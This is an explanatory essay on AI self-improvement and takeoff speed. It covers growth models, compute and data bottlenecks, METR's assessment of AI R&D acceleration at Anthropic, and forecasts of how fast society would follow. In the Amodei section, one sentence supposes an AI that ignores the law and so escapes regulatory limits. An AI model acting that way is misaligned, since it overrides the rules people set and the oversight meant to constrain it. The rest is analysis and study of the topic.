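Developers can often get the same performance from a better-trained model or from a weaker one that they run for longer, and this trade-off gives some idea of how strong the loop might become. Cunningham and colleagues cite 2023 estimates of the trade-off, which imply that one point on the index is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI labour. If research consisted entirely of AI labour, the loop would be at or above the 15% threshold. If AI labour made up half of research and experiments the other half, a point would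 add only between 7.5% and 15%, which is at or below the threshold. Whether the loop reaches the threshold may therefore depend on how much research relies on experiments.

### Experiments and training runs

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research computing power on the final training of its models and most of the rest on experiments. A million AIs doing research would spend much of their time waiting if they had to share the chips that a few thousand human researchers use now.

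In a standard economic formula that gives labour and experiments equal weight, doubling the labour while experiments stay fixed raises research output by only 41%. The loop would then need an *r* above 2 to accelerate. If labour cannot replace experiments at all, extra researchers add nothing. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Cheryl Wu try to find out which case is closer to the truth. Labour substitutes well for computing power in their baseline model, but poorly in a second model that assumes experiments have to be about as large as the leading training runs.

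Eth and Davidson conclude that researchers could find ways around this bottleneck. Better algorithms have reduced the compute needed for experiments in the past. If doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, both inputs double, and the condition for acceleration is again *r* above 1. This argument holds if small experiments are informative. If useful experiments have to grow along with the best models, the compute saved by more efficient training goes to running larger experiments, not more of them.

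They give a similar answer about training a model from scratch, which now takes months. With *r* = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the fifth doubling takes three months, so a three-month training run would begin to hold up progress after less than three years. But if efficiency doubles five times, a run of the same size shrinks from three months to about three days. Developers could keep the pace if they accepted runs of that size, although competition has so far pushed them towards larger ones.

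*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Whitfill, identifies AI research's dependence on computing power as a main reason experts disagree so widely. AI companies could settle much of this disagreement by giving some teams extra researchers and others extra chips, then comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff or twice the computing power.

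### Tasks that AI cannot do

Good's argument assumes that machines do every part of the design work. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones worked out what happens to growth if machines do only some of it. According to New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* (2022), they found that automating invention produces runaway growth only if the automation is complete. Growth stays steady if people still have to do some of the work and that work is important enough.

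If AI cuts nine weeks of a ten-week project to almost nothing but a person still needs one week to choose the direction, research goes at most ten times as fast, however good the AI becomes. That speed-up would be enormous, but it would happen only once. Research couldn't speed up further until AI could do some of the last week's work too.

The same thing can happen within the software. Suppose two processes each use half of a system's computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI repeatedly halves the computing power that process needs, the system's total falls to 75%, 62.5% and then about 56% of the original, but never below 50%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in "growth spurts" for this reason. Progress would accelerate while AI was improving the parts it is good at, and slow down when the other parts came to use most of the computing power.

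*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that picks only the apples within its reach. The robot clears the low branches quickly, and then picking stops until someone builds a taller robot. A new model's early burst of discoveries may therefore be a poor guide to how many it will make the following year.

### Data

AI systems learn most easily from work that a computer can check, such as code, because they can then produce their own training data. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, says much of AI research isn't work of this kind. People learn to run a huge computer cluster, coordinate dozens of projects and judge which idea deserves an experiment through experience, and they rarely write down what they know. He thinks that even if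 every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, gathering enough data would take months and the first attempt to use it would fail. He expects delays like these to add several years to a takeoff.

Davidson replies that humans learn from far less data than AI does. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, which means that much more efficient ways of learning must exist, and he expects automated researchers to find them quickly. An AI with such a method could pick up new skills from a few human examples. In the meantime, companies spend billions of dollars a year on data.

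The teenager is good evidence that better learning methods are possible, but not that AI researchers would find them within months. Reed thinks automated researchers would be weakest at inventing entirely new approaches. A company that builds training environments for AI developers told Transformer that a shortage of human experts already holds it back, and that going faster would only produce "slop". If Reed is right, data limits would stretch a takeoff from months to years but not prevent it.

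### A million researchers at once

The simple model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research. Human researchers rarely manage this because they duplicate work and have to wait for one another's results. Suppose doubling the workforce speeds up research by only 41%. If the estimate of *r* already reflects such losses, acceleration still requires an *r* above 1, but progress speeds up more slowly. With *r* = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the mathematical limit moves from 41 months to about 75.

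Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that the losses are much worse. He compares the assumptions in models of an intelligence explosion with experiments in which many AI agents worked on the same problems. Larger groups solved more problems in a given time, but they could not solve much harder ones, and the gain often shrank quickly as the number of agents grew. He acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like, and extending the curves to a billion agents goes far beyond that data.

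His evidence is strongest against the idea that enormous numbers of today's models could invent what a better model would. It is weaker against a loop in which each generation is also more capable and works faster. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, estimates that AI already works at about 10 times human speed. At that speed, an AI working 168 hours a week rather than 40 would produce about 42 times a person's weekly output, close to Patel's own figure of 50, without any coordination between agents. Waiting for experiments would reduce this gain.

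### Does AI research resemble mathematics?

Patel, quoted at length on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, expects AI to improve at AI research as it did at mathematics. In 2023, AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 a system solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Patel writes that in every field where a computer can check the answers and AI can practise thousands of times, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research is such a field. It also rewards persistence and connecting ideas from neighbouring subjects, which AI is already good at.

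The comparison fits some parts of AI research better than others. A proof is either valid or not, and a computer can easily check a formal one. A developer who wants a program to run faster on a chip can also measure the result immediately. But testing whether a new architecture (the overall design of a neural network) is better may require training a large model, which takes weeks and a lot of money. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with optimisation, where results are easy to check, and less with architecture.

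Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes a similar distinction between engineering and research in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026). He thinks everything needed to automate the engineering side of AI development already exists. He is less sure that models will become creative enough to replace human researchers in finding new directions, and he makes this conditional on existing trends continuing. He still gives a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system will be able to build its own successor without human help.

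Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, doubts that AI's success in mathematics will carry over to other work. In *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that a country could not get rich by training everyone in mathematics and selling their advice. He suspects that clever people have better brain hardware rather than a few general tricks, in which case AI would have to learn most jobs separately. METR has reported that Anthropic's progress recently sped up, but Hanson mentions several less dramatic explanations, including a one-time jump.

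Hanson's objection is stronger against the prediction of a transformed economy than against the loop of AI improving AI. The loop requires AI that is good at AI research, and much of that research is mathematics and coding, the two fields where Hanson agrees that AI has gained most. Progress in AI software could therefore accelerate while other work changed slowly. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this in their model by separating narrow capabilities from broad ones.

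### Ideas that get harder to find

In 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of recursive self-improvement. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress had accelerated but that each unit of progress cost more than the last. They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

Their conclusion is compatible with acceleration, however. In the simple model, ideas get harder to find at every value of *r*. Even with *r* = 2, each doubling of efficiency takes 41% more work than the one before, but progress accelerates because the workforce doubles in the meantime. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point about earlier technologies. Writing, printing and digital networks let more people build on shared results, so progress could speed up even though each step took more effort.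 Rising difficulty rules out an explosion only if difficulty grows faster than AI's ability to deal with it.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude. He considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He argues that any single bottleneck could slow the process, and that every path to better AI eventually meets limits set by energy, materials or the size of atoms. He also compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish bite first. The remaining fish are as hard for a machine to catch as for a person, he argues, because the difficulty comes from the pond.

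Moore's law, one of his main examples, supports his case less than it seems to. Between 1971 and 2014, engineers kept chip performance doubling about every two years, but the research needed to keep up that pace grew 18-fold. Research productivity fell steeply, yet about 21 doublings in performance came from roughly four doublings in research effort, so *r* was about 5. If better chips had raised research effort in full proportion to their performance, progress would have accelerated sharply. It did not, because engineers had to do the research and their numbers did not double every two years. Diminishing returns alone therefore do not guarantee slow growth, but the value of *r* for chips does not establish its value for AI software.

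Thorstad is more persuasive when he criticizes the arguments on the other side. Chalmers had claimed that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, who was not vastly more intelligent than the average person but designed a computer when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that the relation would hold through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but no better at designing computers.

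Arguments for an explosion can rest on strong assumptions. In an illustration Bostrom gives in *Superintelligence*, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. In the simple model, this growth requires an *r* of about 4.5, twice the highest value in the table of estimates.

Thorstad also objects, much as Kelly did, that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather forecasts and the prediction of protein structures. This objection doesn't apply to the simplest form of the loop, in which better software increases the number of AI researchers but not their ability, though it does affect how capable the loop would make AI. A thousandfold gain in software efficiency would add about 45 points to the Epoch index, at the estimated 4.5 points per doubling. That is almost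 three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody knows whether it would amount to superintelligence.

### Which values give a soft course and which a hard one?

The value of *r* determines whether progress speeds up. The starting speed depends on how much research AI can do on the first day after it takes over the research. The table shows how long software efficiency would take to grow about a thousandfold, or ten doublings.

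| First doubling | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 53 years | 10 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 month | 4.5 years | 10 months | 3.3 months |
| 1 day | 53 days | 10 days | 79 hours |

Every entry in the top row is soft by Vinge's definition, even in the column where growth accelerates towards infinity. Only the last entry in the bottom row fits within his hundred hours. Software efficiency has been tripling each year, which means doubling about every 230 days. For it to double in a day, automated research would have to start at 230 times the historical pace, which is hard to imagine given experiments and training runs that last for weeks.

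A loop that slows down can still produce alarmingly fast change. If *r* = 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, each doubling takes a third longer than the one before, but efficiency still grows 32-fold in under ten months, compared with more than three years at the historical rate. Governments would experience this as a very fast takeoff, so evidence that *r* is below 1 would not guarantee a gradual change.

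How much software can improve also affects how abrupt the end could be. With *r* = 2 and a first doubling of 12 months, the last hundred hours before the mathematical limit begin only after efficiency has grown about 90,000-fold. If software can improve only a thousandfold, the process stops after 40 months, and its fastest doubling takes 16 days. If it can improve only 32-fold, the process stops after 34 months, and its fastest doubling takes three months.

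Researchers do not know how much more efficient software can become. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed, but the speed at which people learn suggests that learning methods could improve a lot. Returns would probably fall as software approached its limit, so *r* might start above 1 and later drop below it. Efficiency would then follow an S-curve.

Once software reached its limit, further growth would require more or better chips. AI could help to pay for them, and Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop might sustain acceleration even where the software loop alone is too weak. But the transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and making more chips requires mines, power stations and factories. Thorstad thinks we might well build these faster, but not make the whole process thousands of times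 more efficient overnight.

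## Has a singularity begun, and at what speed?

The heads of several AI companies claim that the Singularity has begun or is near. Altman wrote in 2025 that the takeoff had started. In 2026, Musk said that the world had entered the Singularity, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, described the present as its "foothills". All three run companies that gain customers and investors when people believe such claims, so their word alone is weak evidence.

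Altman, Hassabis and Musk also mean different things. Altman describes feedback loops between AI, research and robots, and someone with the right data could check whether those loops are speeding up progress. Hassabis's image of foothills suggests the early stages of a soft takeoff, since foothills lead gradually to something steeper. Musk's claim is the boldest, and whether it is true depends on how the Singularity is defined. Vinge's 1993 standard requires superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil's law places all of human history on the same accelerating curve, and 2045 is only a threshold on it.

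In September 2026, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, disputed that OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra was AGI, as Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived*. His objection is about the machines' capability, so it counts against the claim that Vinge's Singularity has arrived. It doesn't settle whether Good's loop has started, because a system could speed up AI research without being AGI.

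The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, rejected a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the whole industry to slow down. People might oppose a slowdown because they think no takeoff is under way or because they would welcome a takeoff, so Huang's opposition is little evidence of how fast he thinks AI is improving.

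Bostrom replies that someone crossing an event horizon would notice nothing. If he is right, the fact that life still feels ordinary is not evidence against Altman, and nobody can claim to have felt the crossing, so we need measurements to answer the question. For Good's version, the most useful measurements are how fast AI is improving and how much of that improvement is due to AI.

### METR's study of Anthropic

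METR tried to measure both at Anthropic. Its staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

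METR reasoned that a large acceleration would be surprising. Improvements get harder to find and depend on growing computing power, so some other input would have had to grow remarkably. After seeing the data, most of the project's staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers well-specified tasks, whose results a program or a language model can grade. METR called it highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

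The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration.

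Evidence of a faster pace had already appeared in April, but it relied heavily on one model, Claude Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's scores had been rising in a straight line until that model gained about 8 points in two months. The estimated acceleration depended on where one put the bend in the line. With the bend at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times. With the bend one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or more than four times. METR was able to add three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, which makes it less likely that a single unusual model produced the whole effect.

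Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists other possible causes of the spring jump. Anthropic might have been catching up with its competitors, or it might have made one exceptionally large increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Training compute growing at the same rate should produce the same steady gains as before, so something else must have changed.

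METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its old level. AI contributes mostly by assisting human researchers. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

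### How much do researchers gain?

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express reports that those who used the company's best internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had said of Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figure comes partly from informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treats these polls as very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. If AI makes half of a researcher's work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast.

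When Anthropic's staff were still reporting a fourfold productivity gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a true gain of that size was very unlikely. It would mean that Anthropic valued its current situation only as much as having technical staff who had no AI but did everything, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast.

Counts of code don't rely on people's estimates of their own productivity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, concludes from several standard economic models that coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's output (Kwa, 2026). For example, in a model that gives coding and other work equal weight, output rises 2.8-fold if the amount of code increases eightfold and other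 work stays the same.

Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If a line were now worth half as much, useful code would have risen fourfold, and the same formula would give a gain of exactly two. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR also disagree with his conclusion.

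The technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported smaller gains in the value of their work. They estimated a 1.3-fold gain in March 2025 and a twofold gain in March 2026, and expected a 2.5-fold gain by March 2027. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. METR suspects its staff had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

### What outsiders cannot check

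Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal. Even with the full data, METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret it.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions match his own. He defended the redactions, saying that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. In his statement, included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks. That analysis could supply some of the missing evidence, but Anthropic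 would again decide what to include.

METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR added that it might lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

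The index may exaggerate the change. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define and grade. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. But METR also gives reasons why the index may underestimate the change. Some growth rates had recently risen again, and the index has sometimes understated how quickly a model's practical effects grew.

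Estimates vary so widely that it is hard to know when a company crosses a threshold. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Like Bostrom's traveller, the company may have crossed a line without anyone being able to say when.

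### Is the loop sustaining itself?

Progress can double in pace without an intelligence explosion having begun. In Yudkowsky's chain-reaction arithmetic, the process runs away only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement (*k* above 1). A doubled pace fits a *k* of 0.5, and METR's upper figure, a tripled pace, fits a *k* of about 0.67.

This calculation assumes that each round of improvements has had time to produce the next. If the rounds take many months, a loop with a *k* above 1 could also show a doubled pace in its first year and then keep accelerating. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it has little confidence in this finding.

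The evidence supports Altman's claim that AI is helping to improve AI, at least at one company, but not the claim that Good's ultraintelligent machine already exists, which would not need human researchers for the most important parts of its own training. Vinge's latest expected date, 2030, is still to come. Kelly's soft singularity is compatible with all of this because it allows about a century for the change and does not require any machine to surpass people at everything.

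### Why the public index looks steady

Epoch AI, the research group that runs the public index, reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of nearly 16 points a year. Anthropic's scores were rising about that fast before October 2025, but METR estimates that they have since risen by about 29 points a year.

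Public progress did speed up, but earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, predicted data not used to fit them. Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed it to reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem step by step before answering. METR's baseline period already includes many of these models, so its doubling would be in addition to this acceleration.

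Unreleased models could explain part of the difference. Suppose the score of a company's best internal model rises by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 30 a year afterwards, and the company releases each model six months later. The scores of public models would start rising faster in April 2026. By September they would be only about 6 points above the old trend, and a few unusual results could hide a gap of that size.

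However, if the delay before release stays constant, an acceleration inside companies will soon appear in public scores. If public scores are still rising by 15 points a year in late 2027, either companies are holding back their best models for longer and longer, or the internal acceleration has ended or is limited to Anthropic. If the internal models are as good as Anthropic's data suggest, their release should lift public scores well above the trend.

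In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that the record of public models can still be described as a single jump at Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out. However, the newer internal models raised Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration only to 1.9 times, from the 1.7 it had reported when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Most of the difference between Anthropic's index and the public one must therefore have another cause.

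One possible explanation is Todd's suggestion that Anthropic was catching up. The public trend follows the best model from any company. If the best score rose by 15 points in a year, and Anthropic started the year 8 points behind it and finished level, Anthropic's scores would have risen by 23 points. That is about one and a half times as fast, even if progress at the frontier did not accelerate.

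METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two interpretations of the lower figure. The index might have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later gains. Or Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, and its scores could then be the better guide to real progress. Anthropic's index also includes internal benchmarks, so a point on it may not equal a point on METR's.

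### How forecasts have moved

Some forecasters had expected much less acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz also says that METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

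Todd has extended the trend in Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last tenth of the work is no harder to automate than the first, but AI may learn the easily checked parts of research long before it learns to choose research directions. Mowshowitz also extrapolates when he says that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, and he calls that extrapolation naive.

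Larger panels give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that if AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The survey came before METR's study, and the institute thinks the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

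The panel also used a demanding definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A superhuman AI researcher could therefore arrive in 2027 and AGI in 2050, which would be a very soft takeoff. Lifland does not expect such a long gap, because he thinks going from an automated coder to superintelligence will probably take less than three years. The two groups disagree about both when AI research will be automated and how quickly skill at AI research would turn into skill at everything else.

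In a 2022 survey, AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The researchers then estimated the chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, within two years of that point and within thirty. The median answers were 20% and 80%. These answers favor a speed-up that takes more than two years to arrive, although 20% is high for something so abrupt. They are also dated, since the researchers gave them before the release of ChatGPT.

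The recent pace might also have a temporary cause. *METR Time Horizons* considers the possibility that rapid progress in 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. If the horizon doubled every three and a half months for two years instead of every seven, it would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend. Progress would then return to its earlier rate, but two years ahead of that trend. In this scenario, the slowdown starts in 2026, but Anthropic's data for that year suggest otherwise.

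### Signs of a soft or a hard course

The most direct sign that a singularity has begun would be a change in the pace of progress at the leading companies. The table shows how much progress Anthropic would make after October 2026 if it started at twice its old pace, measured in years of progress at the rate before October 2025.

| Pace after October 2026 | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 23 months |
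|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at twice the old rate | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Doubles every 12 months | 2.9 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Doubles in 12 months, then 6, then 3, and so on | 2.8 | 5.5 | 12.7 |

The last row follows a curve that becomes infinite after 24 months, but for the first year and a half it looks almost the same as ordinary doubling. METR's interval for the past year runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and at that precision another year of data would also do little to distinguish either row from a steady pace. One more assessment in October 2027 might therefore not settle the question. Several during the year, using the same tests and including unreleased models, would be more informative.

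A steady pace of progress would be the clearest evidence for a soft singularity if AI took over much more of the research in the meantime. Suppose Claude led most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027, as Todd's extrapolation implies, but progress stayed at about twice the old rate. Experiments, data or the remaining human tasks would then be limiting self-improvement, as the economic models allow. If AI's share of the work stopped growing instead, we would learn little about the speed of a takeoff, which might still come later.

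The case for a hard course would be much stronger if AI began to make important contributions to model training on its own and each doubling of the pace took less time than the last. If *k* rose gradually, people inside the company would see the pace climb far beyond METR's current estimate before the loop could sustain itself. If a single new model instead raised *k* from 0.5 to above 1, they would have no warning beyond METR's current findings.

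Outsiders might see less of the acceleration if companies kept their best models for their own research. Public scores could rise steadily while internal ones shot upwards, and the eventual release would look like a sudden break. A widening gap between internal and public scores would therefore also be a warning sign. METR's study covers only Anthropic, and similar access to OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help to show whether all the leading companies have sped up or one has caught up.

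Some striking events would be evidence for neither a sudden nor a gradual singularity. If a model answers every question on a benchmark correctly, the benchmark is too easy and can't measure the next model's progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that tests of skill at AI research already have this problem, even with public models. Another announcement that AGI has arrived would depend on the speaker's definition of AGI. Ordinary growth in world output would not distinguish the two versions either, because both Christiano and Yudkowsky expect it at this stage.

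A deliberate slowdown would be the hardest to interpret. If companies trained fewer models, or waited longer between them, scores would rise more slowly whatever the value of *k*. Evaluators couldn't treat the slower pace as evidence of a natural limit without knowing how much research the companies had chosen not to do.

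## How quickly would society and the economy follow?

METR's study measured how fast one company improves its models. In a singularity, AI use would spread more slowly than models improve, and so would AI's effects on the physical world. A takeoff can therefore be hard in model improvement while remaining soft in adoption and physical change for some time.

Suppose an AI system went from human level to far beyond it in the first hundred hours of January 2030. On 5 January, the roads, hospitals and power stations would be the same as in December. Software companies might start using the system that week, but a hospital would first have to change its procedures and satisfy its insurers. A new drug would still need years of trials, and a new power station would still have to be built.

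AI adoption and physical change need separate timelines because different things slow them. Habits, contracts and laws slow adoption, while chemistry, construction and energy supplies slow physical change. A government could abolish a licensing rule in a day, but it has no such control over physical limits such as the speed of cell division.

The clocks also affect one another. AI needs chips and electricity, so slow construction can delay better models. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a talk on a paper he wrote with Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that slow adoption can delay them too. He says AI has already learned what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. His example is self-driving cars, which took decades.

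### The tasks that remain

Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week and AI eliminates 36 of them. The worker can now do the job in four hours, so output per worker can rise tenfold. The actual gain may be smaller, because people may not want ten times as much of the product. Making AI even better at the automated tasks cannot raise output per worker beyond tenfold, because the remaining four hours still have to be worked. If AI removes a share *s* of the hours, output per worker rises by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). The same limit applies to AI research.

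The formula also shows that automating the last tasks raises output the most. Suppose AI takes over another tenth of a job's original hours each year. Output per worker rises by 11% in the first year and 20% in the fifth. In the ninth year it doubles, and in the tenth the limit disappears because the job no longer needs anyone's time. Steady progress in AI would therefore make economic output grow fastest near the end.

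A late rush in growth depends on the last hours of human work being no harder to automate than the first. If AI instead halved the remaining hours every three years, output per worker would double every three years, without a rush at the end. Tasks that still need human labor can therefore either smooth the change or delay its steepest part.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five years. Narayanan reports that forecasters expect radiology to keep growing for decades. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks, and does not attribute the expected growth to any identified skill that AI lacks. Projections are weaker evidence than actual employment, but the case does show that a list of what AI can do is a poor guide to which jobs will shrink. But if radiologists keep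 their jobs mainly because the law requires a doctor's signature, a legislature could quickly remove that protection.

Other bottlenecks lie outside the job. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that earlier technologies have already sped up many of the tasks that AI now does, so those tasks rarely hold up the work. They add that in law and scientific research, competition can turn higher productivity into an arms race. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit file ten times as many pages, each lawyer produces more, but the judge has no more time to read them.

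### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a general account of such limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It has no body but can direct people, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Millions of copies run at once, forming what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

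Amodei rejects both the idea that such an AI would transform the world in seconds or days and the idea that it would add very little. He borrows the economic concept of marginal returns, or how much one more unit of something helps. Extra intelligence helps little when a project is short of something else, just as another pilot helps little when an air force has run out of planes. He lists five things that could run short or get in the way.

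| Limit | Amodei's example | How AI might loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a fixed time | Methods that use cell cultures in place of live animals |
| Lack of data | Physicists cannot tell which theory of particles is right | Help to build a bigger particle accelerator |
| Complexity | Nobody can predict chaotic systems far ahead | Only marginally better prediction |
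| Constraints from humans | Rules on clinical trials, and people's habits | Better trials, or places with less bureaucracy |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | None |

The third column is why Amodei expects the limits to constrain AI most at first. He expects AI to find ways around many of them over time, though never all, so the second and third clocks would start slowly and then speed up. The human constraints apply only to an AI that respects them. Regulation would not slow an AI that ignored the law, but such an AI would still have to wait for cells to grow.

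Biology is his main example. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of progress in the field. He thinks the rate could rise at least tenfold with many more talented researchers. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or lengthy searching. Many of them could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

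This evidence is suggestive but leaves other explanations open. Scientists who make one discovery attract money and staff for the next, so their repeated success may reflect resources as well as skill. CRISPR looks like an obvious opportunity partly because we know it worked. A researcher in 1990 would have had to pick it out from many other curiosities.

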